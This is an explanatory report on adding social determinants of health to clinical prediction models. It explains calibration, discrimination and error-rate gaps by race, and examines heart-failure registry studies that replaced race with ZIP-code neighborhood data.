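# Social Determinants of Health as Inputs to Clinical Prediction Models: Evidence on Racial Gaps

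## Social determinants, prediction models and how racial gaps are measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the chance of a medical event, such as death during a hospital stay, readmission within a month or a heart attack in the next ten years. Developers build one from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. They choose the inputs (age, blood pressure, diagnoses, lab results), fit the model so that its estimates match those outcomes as closely as possible, and then test it on patients whose records they held back. Some models are simple enough to calculate by hand, with a few points for each risk factor, while others use machine learning to combine hundreds of variables. Doctors and hospitals use the estimates to decide who gets a drug, a scan or an intensive care bed.

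In the United States, many clinical prediction models are less accurate for Black patients than for white patients, or miss a larger share of the Black patients who go on to have the predicted event. One proposed remedy is to add social determinants of health, which are the non-medical conditions in which people live, such as income, education, housing, neighborhood and access to care. Social inputs are social determinants that developers include in a model as variables alongside the medical ones.

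Hardly anyone disputes that social determinants affect health. Tan, Hatef and colleagues (2020), in *Including Social and Behavioral Determinants in Predictive Models*, cite estimates that attribute only 10% to 20% of deaths to a lack of good medical care. They also found that models with social variables had not yet predicted better than models with clinical variables alone. A factor that strongly affects health can add little to a prediction because diagnoses and test results already reflect most of its effect. Even a factor that improves prediction overall may not change the difference between Black and white patients.

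### How social inputs reach a model

The easiest way to add social determinants to a prediction model is to use the patient's address. Nearly every hospital record includes a ZIP code, and the Census Bureau's American Community Survey publishes figures for small areas across the whole country, such as median income, the share of adults without a high school diploma and the share of households without a car. An analyst matches the two by ZIP code or county and assigns each patient the figures for that area. These area-level data describe where the patient lives, while individual-level data describe the patient.

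Analysts often combine the census figures into a deprivation index, a single score for how disadvantaged an area is. The Social Deprivation Index (SDI) uses seven measures, including poverty, schooling, crowded housing and car ownership. The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) uses 17 measures of income, education, employment and housing, and ranks neighborhoods much smaller than a ZIP code.

Area-level data miss differences between people who live in the same area. A ZIP code can hold tens of thousands of people, and a surgeon and a hospital cleaner who both live there get the same score. If the Black residents are on average poorer than their white neighbors, adjusting for the score does not account for that difference, a problem called residual confounding.

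Individual-level data avoid this but are harder to get. The diagnosis codes on American hospital bills include "Z codes" for problems such as homelessness, unemployment or low literacy. Clinicians seldom enter them, so a missing code is weak evidence that the patient has no such problem. Some clinics give patients a questionnaire about food, rent and transport, which provides better information, but only about patients who were asked and chose to answer. Clinical notes may also mention that a patient lives alone or sleeps in his car, and software can extract such facts with keyword searches or, more recently, language models. Insurers also buy consumer data. Tan and colleagues describe a company that mines voter registration, education records and histories of evictions and liens.

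The social determinants added to prediction models can differ widely. Tan and colleagues cite a review that counted 744 different social, behavioral and environmental variables across 178 articles, and they found no guidelines on which to prefer. They also cite a review of 106 prediction studies built on electronic records. Thirty-six of those studies had social determinants in a final model, and in 19 of the 36 the only one was race or ethnicity, which social inputs are now supposed to replace.

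### Why race was an input, and why it is going

Adjusting medical measurements for race is older than statistical modeling. In *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) trace the practice to the spirometer, a mid-nineteenth-century device for measuring lung capacity. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, used it to compare enslaved Black Americans with free white Americans. He found lower readings among the enslaved and, ignoring malnutrition and living conditions, took them as evidence that Black people were fit for slavery. In 1974 a study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference in lung function between Black and white men, again without properly accounting for their circumstances, and manufacturers built a version of that figure into spirometers around the world.

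Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood. As Mensah (2026) recounts in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, researchers saw that Black patients had more creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function, so the equations of 1999 and 2009 raised the estimate for anyone recorded as Black, by about 16% in the 2009 version. The higher estimates made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which could delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list. In cardiology, the Pooled Cohort Equations of 2013, which doctors used to decide whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins, had separate formulas for patients classed as "African American" and as "White or other".

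Most modern developers who put race into a model wanted accuracy, and race often improved the fit. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) discuss a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean. It gave white women higher chances than Black or Hispanic women. They argue that race improves the fit by standing in for factors the calculator lacks, some clinical and some not, such as income, education and access to care.

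That explanation is also the argument for using social inputs. If race predicts illness because it is correlated with poverty, poor housing and distant clinics, then a model with good measurements of those things should gain little from including race. Leaving race out would also avoid treating a social category as if it were biology. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers account for social determinants and structural racism. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every developer ask whether non-medical factors can "augment or replace race". The argument depends on good measurements, though, and Were and colleagues warn that new variables can be redundant or add noise. A ZIP code average, for example, is a poor substitute for a patient's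 own income.

Most of the best-known tools dropped race without adding any social input. The revised birth calculator replaces race with chronic hypertension. The 2021 kidney equations dropped the race term, and one version adds a second blood marker, cystatin C. The new lung equations average the old race-specific ones. Among these prominent tools, only the heart calculator gained a social input. Its successor, the PREVENT equations (Predicting Risk of cardiovascular disease EVENTs), leaves out race and can include a deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code.

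By November 2026, many specialty societies had accepted the case for removing race from clinical algorithms, but hospitals and laboratories were changing more slowly. In *From Recommendation to Reality*, Vyas and Levy (2026) count at least eight algorithms that developers had revised to exclude race since 2020. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen welcomes the 2026 American heart guidelines, which replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT, but notes that some race-based guidance on heart failure remains. KFF's November 2026 brief, *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

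*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the race-free kidney equation unevenly in the five years since its release. Vyas and Levy discuss a survey of 66 clinicians in which about half said their laboratory had switched to a race-free lung-function equation. Only 29% of those approached responded, and most respondents worked in academic centers, so the national share is probably lower. The Department of Veterans Affairs changed its kidney tests quickly but paused the lung change over concerns that it would shift disability payments and discourage surgeons from operating on Black patients with lung cancer.

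Nobody has a full list of the clinical algorithms that still adjust for race. University of Pittsburgh researchers had found at least 40, according to *Race-based algorithms to guide care are difficult to change*, a digest by the nursing leadership body AONL of a September 2024 news report. A Digital Medicine Society brief for the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) describes a "long tail" of lesser-known tools in record systems, laboratory ranges and vendor software.

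A federal rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), requires federally funded health programs to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A court struck down only the gender identity parts of the wider 2024 rule, and a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest stayed in force. Later that year, the federal health department dropped the test that treats a policy's unequal effects as discrimination even if they are unintended, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). It is unclear how much force the duty on decision tools will have after this change.

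Some researchers who take racial bias seriously still object to removing race from all clinical prediction models. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a colorectal cancer risk model that relies on family history, using data in which the quality of that history differed by race. Adjusting for race improved the predictions and raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group. Horsfall and colleagues cite a 2024 review by a US government agency that found that the effect of removing race depends heavily on the clinical context. Adding social inputs such as the patient's neighborhood may also do nothing to correct errors caused by a badly recorded medical variable.

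### What "accurate" means

Researchers judge a prediction model on two qualities, and a model can have either without the other. The first is discrimination, which here means the ability to rank patients by risk, not prejudice. The usual measure is the C statistic. Among all pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, it is the share in which the model gave the first patient a higher risk, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, the C statistic equals the AUROC, the name that machine-learning papers tend to use.

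Because it depends only on order, the C statistic is blind to the size of the estimates. Halve every predicted risk and it does not move, though the model now tells patients in real danger that they have half the risk they do. Calibration covers this. A well-calibrated model's predictions agree with what happens: of 100 patients with a 10% predicted risk, about 10 have the outcome. (This holds for the outcome in the records. Where that is a skewed stand-in for the one that matters, a problem known as label bias, good calibration can be false comfort.)

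A hospital that uses a prediction model has to choose a threshold, the predicted risk above which it flags or treats a patient. The threshold should be set where the expected benefit of acting starts to exceed the expected harm and expense, so a cheap blood test deserves a lower threshold than a risky operation. The false negative rate, which some papers call underdiagnosis, is the share of patients who had the outcome whom the model did not flag. The false positive rate is the share of patients who did not have the outcome whom the model flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives and adds false positives. Studies that compare an old model with a new one may also report net reclassification improvement, a measure of how often the new model moves patients' predicted risk in the right direction.

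"Racial gap" can refer to a gap in a model's discrimination, calibration or error rates, and papers do not always specify which.

A gap in discrimination means that the model ranks Black patients by risk less accurately than it ranks white patients, so its C statistic is lower for Black patients. The gap may reflect poorer data or missing risk factors. It may also reflect the make-up of the group, since patients with similar risks are hard for any model to rank.

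A calibration gap means that the same predicted risk corresponds to different real risks in different groups. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% of white patients and 15% of Black patients have the outcome. The model understates risk for Black patients, so they must have a higher real risk than white patients to reach the same threshold. A calibration gap is the most direct evidence that a model is wrong for a group.

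The harm from a calibration gap depends on where it falls relative to the decision threshold. Coots and colleagues fitted two simple diabetes models to survey data on about 18,000 Americans. Both used age and body mass index, and one also used race. The model without race substantially underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for white people. Yet at the recommended screening threshold of 1.5%, 94% of people got the same recommendation from both models. Most of the rest had risks near the threshold, where screening and not screening are about equally good choices. By the researchers' simplified calculation, including race increased the overall benefit of screening by only 0.2%.

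### Why unequal error rates can mislead

A gap in error rates is the easiest of the three to explain to the public, but also the easiest to misread. As an invented example, suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for everyone, and a hospital flags all patients with a risk of 10% or more. Group A has 1,000 patients, half at 5% risk and half at 20%. Group B also has 1,000 patients, with 800 at 5% and 200 at 20%.

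| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% risk (not flagged) | 500 | 800 |
| Patients at 20% risk (flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| Outcomes among the unflagged | 25 | 40 |
| Outcomes among the flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 25 of 125 = 20% | 40 of 80 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 400 of 875 = 46% | 160 of 920 = 17% |

The model misses half of the group B patients who have the outcome but only a fifth of those in group A. This gap comes entirely from the two groups' different distributions of risk. A larger share of group B is at low risk, so a larger share of its cases occur among people whom nobody had good reason to flag. Every predicted risk in the table is correct, and two patients with the same risk get the same treatment whichever group they belong to. The C statistics are also nearly identical, at 0.67 for group A and 0.66 for group B.

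To lower group B's false negative rate to 20%, matching group A's, the hospital would have to flag 480 more group B patients, each with a 5% risk. This would catch 24 more cases but also flag 456 more people who never have the outcome. The hospital would still not flag group A patients with the same risk.

The same pattern appears in real data on lung cancer screening. Coots and colleagues applied a published lung cancer risk model to participants in a large screening trial, using the recommended 2% threshold. The model's false negative rate was 44% for Hispanic people, 28% for Asian people, 13% for white people and 10% for Black people. Equalizing these rates at about 15% would require separate thresholds, ranging from 1.1% for Hispanic people to 2.3% for Black people. Some Black patients who would benefit from a scan would then not get one, and some Hispanic and Asian patients would get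 a scan that was more likely to harm than help them.

Error rates can still matter, because a high one sometimes reflects a faulty model. If 80 of the 800 unflagged patients in group B had the outcome instead of 40, their real risk would be 10%, but the model would still predict 5%. This error would raise the false negative rate to 67%. Comparing predicted with observed risk inside group B distinguishes this case from the harmless one, which the error rate alone cannot do.

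Social inputs have their best chance of helping in a less obvious case, where a model is perfectly calibrated for a group but gives the same prediction to patients whose risks differ. Suppose that of the 800 group B patients at "5% risk", 600 have stable housing and a 2% risk, while 200 lack it and have a 14% risk. Their average risk is still 5%, so a calibration check would not detect the problem. Adding housing to the model moves the 200 above the threshold. Group B's false negative rate falls from 50% to 15% and its C statistic rises from 0.66 to 0.76, but its false positive rate also rises, from 17% to 36%. The model stays calibrated. If housing had instead split group A's patients in this way and made no difference in group B, the C statistic for all patients together could still have risen, but nothing would have changed for group B, whose cases the model was missing.

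## Death in hospital from heart failure: a national registry study

Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, is the most common reason for a hospital stay among Americans aged 65 and over. About 3% of patients die before they leave. Doctors would like to identify those patients on the day of admission, and several research groups have built models for this using the Get With The Guidelines-Heart Failure registry. The American Heart Association runs the registry to improve care, and trained staff at each hospital enter the details of every stay. Hospitals join voluntarily (AJMC, 2025), so the registry is a large but not random sample of American hospitals.

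Researchers first used the registry to build a risk score that gives Black patients a lower predicted risk. In a 2022 study in *JAMA Cardiology*, Matthew Segar, Ambarish Pandey and colleagues used the registry to try to predict risk without race. They found that neighborhood data improved predictions only for Black patients, as supporters of social inputs would hope.

### The old score

*A validated risk score for in-hospital mortality in patients with heart failure* (Peterson et al., 2010) studied 39,783 patients admitted to 198 registry hospitals between 2005 and 2007, of whom 2.86% died in the hospital. It used logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes in which each input multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Seven inputs predicted death: age, systolic blood pressure, heart rate, blood sodium, blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work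 poorly), chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and "nonblack race". The C statistic was 0.75 in the patients used to build the formula and in those held back to test it.

Medical Algorithms' *American Heart Association Get With the Guidelines Heart Failure (GWTG-HF) Score* lists the points a doctor adds up to get a patient's score. A heart rate of 105 or more adds 8 points and chronic lung disease adds 2. Black patients get 0 points for race and everyone else gets 3. A total between 34 and 50 means a 1% to 5% chance of death, and a total between 51 and 57 means 5.1% to 10%. A Black patient with 49 points is therefore in the lower band, while a white patient whose other points are the same has 52 and is in the higher one.

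Based on the bands, the odds of death rise by roughly 11% with each point, so the three points raise them by about 37%. A Black patient's odds are therefore about 27% lower than those of an otherwise identical patient. If the other patient's risk is 5%, the Black patient's is about 3.7%.

American hospital records show a similar difference. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Outcomes and Treatment of Patients*, a nationwide analysis of about 1.1 million people admitted with heart failure, 1.83% of Black patients and 3.09% of white patients died in the hospital. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had 26% lower odds of dying in the hospital than white patients, so the race term in the old score reflects a real pattern.

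But in-hospital death is a narrow outcome that depends partly on who is admitted. Rao, Mentz and colleagues (2022), in *Neighborhood Socioeconomic Disadvantage and Hospitalized Heart Failure Outcomes*, cite evidence that Black patients who come in with worsening heart failure are about ten years younger than white patients and more likely to go home without being admitted. They also suggest that some people from disadvantaged areas die at home without intensive treatment. In the population as a whole, the racial difference is reversed. Kennedy, in *SDOH Improves Performance of Heart Failure Mortality Predictive Model*, cites a study in which young Black men died of heart failure at 2.6 times the rate of young white men, and young Black women at almost three times the rate of young white women.

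So a score can accurately predict deaths before discharge and still mislead a doctor who reads it as a measure of how much care a patient needs. Pandey raised a similar objection in an interview carried by The Hospitalist, saying that if Black patients count as lower risk, they may not get treatments that doctors assign by risk. MDCalc's online version, *GWTG-Heart Failure Risk Score*, now makes race optional and includes a warning that it gives Black patients a lower risk when all other inputs are the same.

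### The new models

Segar and colleagues used registry data on hospital stays from 2010 to 2020. They trained their models on 123,634 patients, 19% of them Black, and tested them on another 82,420. They put everyone who was not Black into a single group that was 91% white, so their "non-Black" results are in effect results for white patients.

They used random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, instead of a points score. Each tree learns from a random sample of patients and splits them repeatedly by criteria such as whether systolic blood pressure is below 100. Each split can use only a few randomly chosen inputs, which keeps the trees from all being alike. The forest averages the trees' predictions. Because later splits can depend on earlier ones, a forest can capture patterns that a simple sum of points misses, such as low sodium mattering more in a patient whose kidneys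 are failing.

The researchers trained race-specific forests, one on Black patients and another on non-Black patients, and a race-agnostic forest on all patients. If the same blood pressure or lab result indicated a different risk for Black patients, the separate models should predict better.

The social inputs were all area-level, matched to patients by ZIP code. According to The Hospitalist, they included:

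- household income
- the poverty rate
- the unemployment rate
- the number of adults without a high school degree
- the vacancy rate
- the share of residents older than 65

Another input, the share of older residents, is odd to count as a social determinant because it describes the neighbors' ages rather than how they live.

Segar and colleagues tested the forests on three sets of patients. The first was the 82,420 they had held back. The second was a much larger registry group, meant to resemble ordinary practice, whose records could each lack up to half of the inputs. The third was from outside the registry, in the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study (ARIC), a long-running project that tracks heart disease in several American communities.

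| Model and patients | C statistic, Black patients | C statistic, non-Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old registry score | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Forests, 82,420 held-back registry patients | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Forests, 553,506 registry patients with less complete records | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Forests, 3,469 ARIC patients | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The forests beat the old score by 0.12 for Black patients and 0.13 for non-Black patients. Little of this improvement can have come from neighborhood data, because those data added nothing for non-Black patients, who gained just as much. The method itself probably accounts for much of it, since the forests also beat logistic regressions that Segar and colleagues refitted with race as an input.

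Incomplete records lowered the random forests' performance by 0.07 in both groups, to about the 0.75 that the old score achieved on its own patients in 2010. The comparison is rough because the patients were different.

The table also shows that social inputs had almost no gap in discrimination to close. The old score ranked Black patients no better or worse than non-Black patients, and the forests' C statistics for the two groups differed by 0.01 in every test. Even that difference may be noise. If about 3% of the held-back patients died, the C statistic for the Black patients among them has a margin of error of about 0.02. The ARIC test is far less precise, because at the same death rate its 1,205 Black patients would include only about 35 deaths, for a margin of about 0.09. It is reassuring that the forests worked on patients from another source, but that test had too few patients to detect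 a small racial gap.

### One model or two

The race-specific and race-agnostic forests performed identically in both the registry and ARIC. The same research group had seemed to find the opposite a year earlier. Healio's *Race-specific models, machine learning improves HF prediction vs. traditional risk scores* (2021) describes the group's models for predicting which healthy adults over 40 would develop heart failure. The group built separate models for Black and white adults, each with 39 variables, and each model did better in people of the matching race.

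Differences in data and outcomes may explain why separate models by race had an advantage in the 2021 work but not in the 2022 study. In the 2021 work, the Black participants used for training came from the Jackson Heart Study and the white participants from ARIC, so each race's model also reflected one cohort's location and measurement methods. In the 2022 study, both groups came from the same registry. The outcomes also differed, and race could matter more for who develops heart failure than for who dies once admitted.

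Equal C statistics within each racial group are weaker evidence against using race than they appear to be. The old score adds three points for every non-Black patient. This doesn't change how patients rank within either group, so removing the points would leave both C statistics unchanged and affect only calibration. Black patients die in the hospital less often than other patients with the same clinical facts, so a points score without race would tend to overestimate their risk of dying there and slightly underestimate everyone else's.

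Segar and colleagues checked calibration with regression slopes, which compare observed death rates with predicted ones, and found it adequate in ARIC. A slope shows whether real risk rises as steeply as predicted risk, but on its own it cannot detect a model that puts every Black patient's risk one percentage point too high, because the slope would be the same. Comparing average predicted and observed death rates for each race would be a more direct check.

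### What the ZIP codes added

Segar and colleagues measured the contribution of the social inputs in a separate comparison, which they report only for the registry. They added the ZIP code data to a forest that used only clinical inputs. This improved discrimination, the model's usefulness for decisions and its reclassification of patients for Black patients, but none of these for non-Black patients. They report a net reclassification improvement of 0.22 in Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30).

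Net reclassification improvement, or NRI, compares each patient's predicted risk under the old model and the new one. A good change raises the risk of patients who die and lowers the risk of patients who survive. The formula adds up the net share of good changes in each group:

NRI = (share of deaths moved up − share of deaths moved down) + (share of survivors moved down − share of survivors moved up)

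The result can range from −2 to 2. In one version, a patient counts as moved only if the new prediction crosses a boundary between risk categories, such as 5%. In the category-free version, any change counts, however small. Segar and colleagues report 0.22 without giving risk categories, which suggests they used the category-free version.

Here is an invented hospital with 40 deaths and 1,000 survivors:

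| | Risk moved up | Risk moved down | Contribution to NRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 patients who died | 26 | 14 | (26 − 14) / 40 = 0.30 |
| 1,000 patients who survived | 540 | 460 | (460 − 540) / 1,000 = −0.08 |

The NRI is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, the same as in the registry, even though the new model moved 486 patients in the right direction and 554 in the wrong one. It is positive because the formula gives the 40 deaths as much weight as the 1,000 survivors, so it can't be read as the percentage of patients who got a better prediction. The real split among Black patients in the registry may look nothing like this, but we can't rule it out from the 0.22 alone.

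Statisticians also warn that a model can have a high NRI without containing any new information. Suppose a new model exaggerates the old one, raising every risk that was above average and lowering every risk that was below it. No patient changes rank, so the C statistic stays the same. But most patients who die already had above-average predictions, so the new model raises their risks, which increases the NRI. If 75% of those who died and 40% of survivors were above average, the NRI is (0.75 − 0.25) + (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.70. That would look like a large improvement, but if the old model was well calibrated, the new one is worse.

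Decision curves are a better check, and Segar and colleagues used them. A decision curve plots, at each possible threshold, the deaths a model flags minus a penalty for every survivor it flags. The penalty depends on the threshold. A hospital that acts at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary alerts for each useful one, so nine flagged survivors cancel out one flagged death. Exaggerating well-calibrated risks does not improve a decision curve. The curves improved for Black patients when the researchers added ZIP code data, so the gain is probably real, though 0.22 is a poor guide to its size.

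### Why the gain appeared only in Black patients

Rao and colleagues studied neighborhoods and hospital deaths in the same registry, and their results partly conflict with those of Segar and colleagues. They scored each ZIP code area on six census measures, covering income, home values, investment or rental income, schooling and professional jobs, and sorted patients into five groups by their area's national rank.

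Before adjustment, 2% of patients from the most disadvantaged areas died in hospital, compared with 3% from the least disadvantaged. Patients from the most disadvantaged areas were much younger, averaging 67 years old compared with 76. After adjustment for age, other demographic factors and existing illnesses, their odds of death were 28% higher than those of patients from the least disadvantaged areas.

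An effect of that size leaves little room to improve how patients are ranked by risk. In Peterson and colleagues' data, the clinical score separated patients so well that the average predicted risk in the top tenth was more than 24 times that in the bottom tenth.

Rao and colleagues also tested whether the link between neighborhood and death differed by race, and found no evidence that it did. This casts some doubt on the idea that neighborhood matters only for Black patients. The figures behind that idea are in The Hospitalist. For Black patients, five social inputs were among the 20 strongest predictors of death: income, vacancy, unemployment, the share of adults without a high school degree and the share of residents over 65. Together they accounted for 11.6% of the population-attributable risk, which is the share of deaths that would not happen if a factor's effect disappeared, assuming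 the factor causes them. For non-Black patients, the only social input in the top 20 was the share of residents over 65, which accounted for 0.5%.

Part of that contrast comes from the top-20 cutoff. The total for non-Black patients would exclude a social input that ranked 21st, while the total for Black patients sums five inputs.

Where people live probably explains more of the difference. In Rao and colleagues' data, Black patients made up 42% of patients from the most disadvantaged areas and 9% of those from the least disadvantaged. If about a fifth of all their patients were Black, which is roughly the registry's usual share, then about 40% of Black patients lived in the most disadvantaged areas, against about 14% of everyone else. If living in those areas raised the odds of death by 28% in both groups, it would account for roughly 10% of hospital deaths among Black patients and 4% among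 others. This crude calculation comes close to the 11.6% for Black patients without assuming that poverty harms them more than it harms white people. It does not come close to the 0.5% for other patients, so the two analyses still disagree about them.

The lack of improvement in non-Black patients is unlikely to be due to chance, since there were more than four times as many of them as Black patients. A more plausible explanation is that ZIP code averages describe white patients in mixed areas less well. Confirming this would require individual incomes, which the social inputs did not include.

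Many patients' records had no ZIP code. Rao and colleagues could use only 321,314 (54%) of the 593,053 heart failure stays that hospitals recorded between 2017 and 2020, because the others lacked a ZIP code or complete information on what happened in the hospital. *Race, Social Determinants of Health, and Length of Stay*, a registry study that also relied on ZIP codes, covered a similar number, 301,500. Segar and colleagues' data go back to 2010, so their coverage may differ, but any test of neighborhood inputs in this registry has to leave out a large share of patients or estimate their missing data. If the hospitals that record ZIP codes differ from those that do not, the gain for Black patients may not hold at the hospitals that do not.

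The ZIP codes missing from the registry affect the evidence for such a model more than its use. A hospital knows the address of nearly every patient it admits, including those whose ZIP codes it doesn't send to the registry, so it could still use neighborhood data at the bedside.

### The claim that race is now unnecessary

*JAMA Cardiology* published the study with an editorial and an editor's note. The strongest claim came from Clyde Yancy and Sadiya Khan, who wrote in the note that combining demographics, other illnesses and social determinants with machine learning "obviates race and ethnicity in risk prediction". They proposed the approach as a possible template for future models.

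The best support for this is that the race-specific and race-agnostic forests performed equally well, but that result is not evidence for social inputs in particular. Segar and colleagues found it in both ARIC and the registry, while they report the gain from ZIP code data only in the registry. The result may only mean that race adds little to a flexible model with good clinical data, with or without neighborhood data. To separate these explanations, the study would need to compare forests with and without race, each with and without social inputs, and check the calibration of each in Black patients.

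Yancy and Khan also praised the careful use of individual-level, neighborhood-level and hospital-level social factors, but Segar and colleagues measured the gain only from neighborhood-level inputs. Because Black patients are so concentrated in disadvantaged areas, ZIP code poverty and unemployment rates carry some information about a patient's race. That may be harmless or even helpful, but leaving race out of the inputs does not make a random forest fully race-free.

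Lewis (2022), in the accompanying editorial, *Machine Learning and Social Determinants of Health*, focused more on how hospitals use the predictions. The Hospitalist quotes him urging researchers to go beyond predicting which groups are at higher risk and to use the data to lower individual patients' risk, for instance by getting recommended drugs to people who cannot afford much out of pocket. Segar and colleagues were more careful than the editors, and Kennedy reports that they called for more research to make sure that such models improve health without adding to existing disparities.

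That research would have to count errors. Segar and colleagues measured performance using discrimination, calibration and decision curves, but not false negative rates by race, so it is unclear from their study whether adding ZIP code data helped the model miss fewer of the Black patients who died. Neither the C statistic nor the NRI can replace that count, which depends on the threshold a hospital picks.

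*Explainable mortality prediction models incorporating social health determinants and physical frailty* also leaves open whether Black patients benefited. It used individual-level inputs, including primary language and type of insurance, to predict deaths among heart failure patients in intensive care. The model reached an AUROC of 0.836 for death in the hospital, but that figure covers all patients together. HealthITAnalytics' *Using Social Determinants of Health Data in Machine Learning Reduced Bias* reports that a team at Northwestern Medicine added 15 social measures to models built on the same registry and did examine missed patients by group.

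## Long stay or death in heart failure: which patients the model misses

In the Northwestern study, published in *Circulation: Heart Failure* in 2022, Li, Wang and Luo asked whether models built on the Get With The Guidelines registry missed more patients in some groups than in others. Developers seldom check this. Of the 60 papers read in full for one literature review of heart disease algorithms, only three highlighted differences in performance between men and women.

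Li, Wang and Luo trained five kinds of machine-learning model on the records of 210,368 patients to predict a composite outcome of a long hospital stay or death in the hospital. They then added 15 social inputs based on where patients lived, including the Social Deprivation Index and the Area Deprivation Index.

A random forest did best of the five models, though Li, Wang and Luo call its predictive power modest. It also "selectively underdiagnosed" female, Black and disadvantaged patients, missing a larger share of the cases in those groups. Yuan Luo, the senior author, adds in comments carried by HealthITAnalytics that the model did worse for people who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Luo presents the social inputs as a correction that lets a model learn to adjust for patients' circumstances.

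### How much the gap narrowed

Li, Wang and Luo write in their abstract that social inputs "can significantly improve fairness without compromising model performance". The abstract gives no error rates, and the claims about fairness and performance could each fit quite different results.

In a study this large, even a small improvement can be statistically significant. If the researchers held back a fifth of the patients for testing, a fifth of those were Black, and a quarter had the outcome, the test set would include about 2,100 Black patients and 8,400 others who stayed long or died. With those numbers, a racial gap of only 2.5 percentage points in the false negative rate would be statistically significant. A "significant" improvement could therefore mean that the gap fell from 15 points to 1 or only from 15 to 12.

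The abstract's phrase "without compromising" means only that overall accuracy did not fall. Luo goes further in a podcast interview on Audioboom, saying that developers often expect to give up accuracy for equity but that here the social inputs improved both. *Large Language Models for Integrating Social Determinant of Health Data* (Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues, 2024) describes the gains in performance and fairness as moderate, but its summary deserves little weight because it wrongly gives the outcome as readmission within 30 days. The abstract's wording is the safest of the three, and it leaves open the possibility that accuracy did not improve.

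### More cases caught, or just more patients flagged

Simply flagging more patients lowers the false negative rate, so a lower rate is good evidence for social inputs only if the number of false alarms stayed about the same.

That number may well have risen. If patients from poor areas tend to stay longer, adding ZIP code data raises their predicted risk, so more of them cross the threshold, including some who will go home on time. For patients from rich areas, the model raises fewer false alarms but misses more cases.

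Here is an invented group of 1,000 Black patients, 250 of whom stay long or die:

| | Clinical inputs only | With social inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Long stays flagged | 110 of 230 | 140 of 230 |
| Deaths flagged | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False negative rate, composite | 130 of 250 = 52% | 100 of 250 = 40% |
| False negative rate, deaths alone | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 175 of 750 = 23% | 235 of 750 = 31% |

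The model finds 30 more cases but raises 60 more false alarms. On its own, the 12-point drop in the false negative rate would look like a clear success for fairness. The change may be worthwhile if a flag brings an early visit from a social worker, but not if it uses up a scarce bed. The C statistic for all patients together could be unchanged despite the results in this table.

A fair comparison would set both models to flag the same share of Black patients and count the cases each one caught. If the model with social inputs still caught more, it would be better at separating patients who have these outcomes from those who don't, and the hospital could not get the same result by lowering the other model's threshold.

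### What the composite outcome counts

The invented table also has the model missing exactly as many dying patients as before. The composite outcome makes this hard to rule out.

Li, Wang and Luo sensibly pooled death with long stays, because a model that predicted length of stay alone would score a death on the second day as a good result. But deaths in hospital are rare in this registry, at about 3% of patients. Even if only the longest tenth of stays counted as long, deaths would make up only about a quarter of the cases, and under a looser definition they would make up less. The false negative rate for the composite is therefore mostly a false negative rate for long stays.

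Black patients with heart failure are less likely than white patients to die in the hospital, as the national figures in the previous section showed, but they stay longer. A model could miss too many long stays among Black patients while predicting their deaths well, or even overestimating them, and its performance on the composite outcome would average the two.

Neighborhood data also seem to be more informative about length of stay than about death. The registry study that linked ZIP codes to length of stay found that social factors accounted for 25.8% of the attributable risk of a prolonged stay among Black patients and 10.1% among others. For death in hospital, Segar's group found 11.6% and 0.5%. The comparison is loose because the two analyses may not have used the same social factors, and attributable risk does not measure improvement in prediction. Still, it suggests that most of the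 additional Black patients the Northwestern models identified with social inputs had long stays and survived.

### Why Black patients stay longer

A long stay can mean that a patient is very ill, but it can also mean that nobody has found a free nursing home bed, that an insurer has not approved the transfer, or that the hospital is slow to discharge all its patients. The number of days in the record doesn't distinguish between these causes.

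Zheng, Tisdale and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *Disparities in Hospital Length of Stay Across Race and Ethnicity*. They analyzed 303,730 patients in the same registry, admitted between 2017 and 2020. They adjusted for demographics, other illnesses and how sick patients were, and left out patients who died in the hospital.

| Group | Adjusted stay, days | 95% confidence interval |
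|---|---|---|
| White (non-Hispanic) | 5.32 | 5.25 to 5.39 |
| Black | 5.72 | 5.62 to 5.82 |
| Hispanic | 5.94 | 5.79 to 6.08 |
| Indigenous American or Pacific Islander | 6.06 | 5.85 to 6.27 |

Black patients stayed in the hospital about ten hours longer than white patients whose records showed similar severity of illness. The difference came mainly from patients discharged to a nursing facility or hospice, which takes the most arranging.

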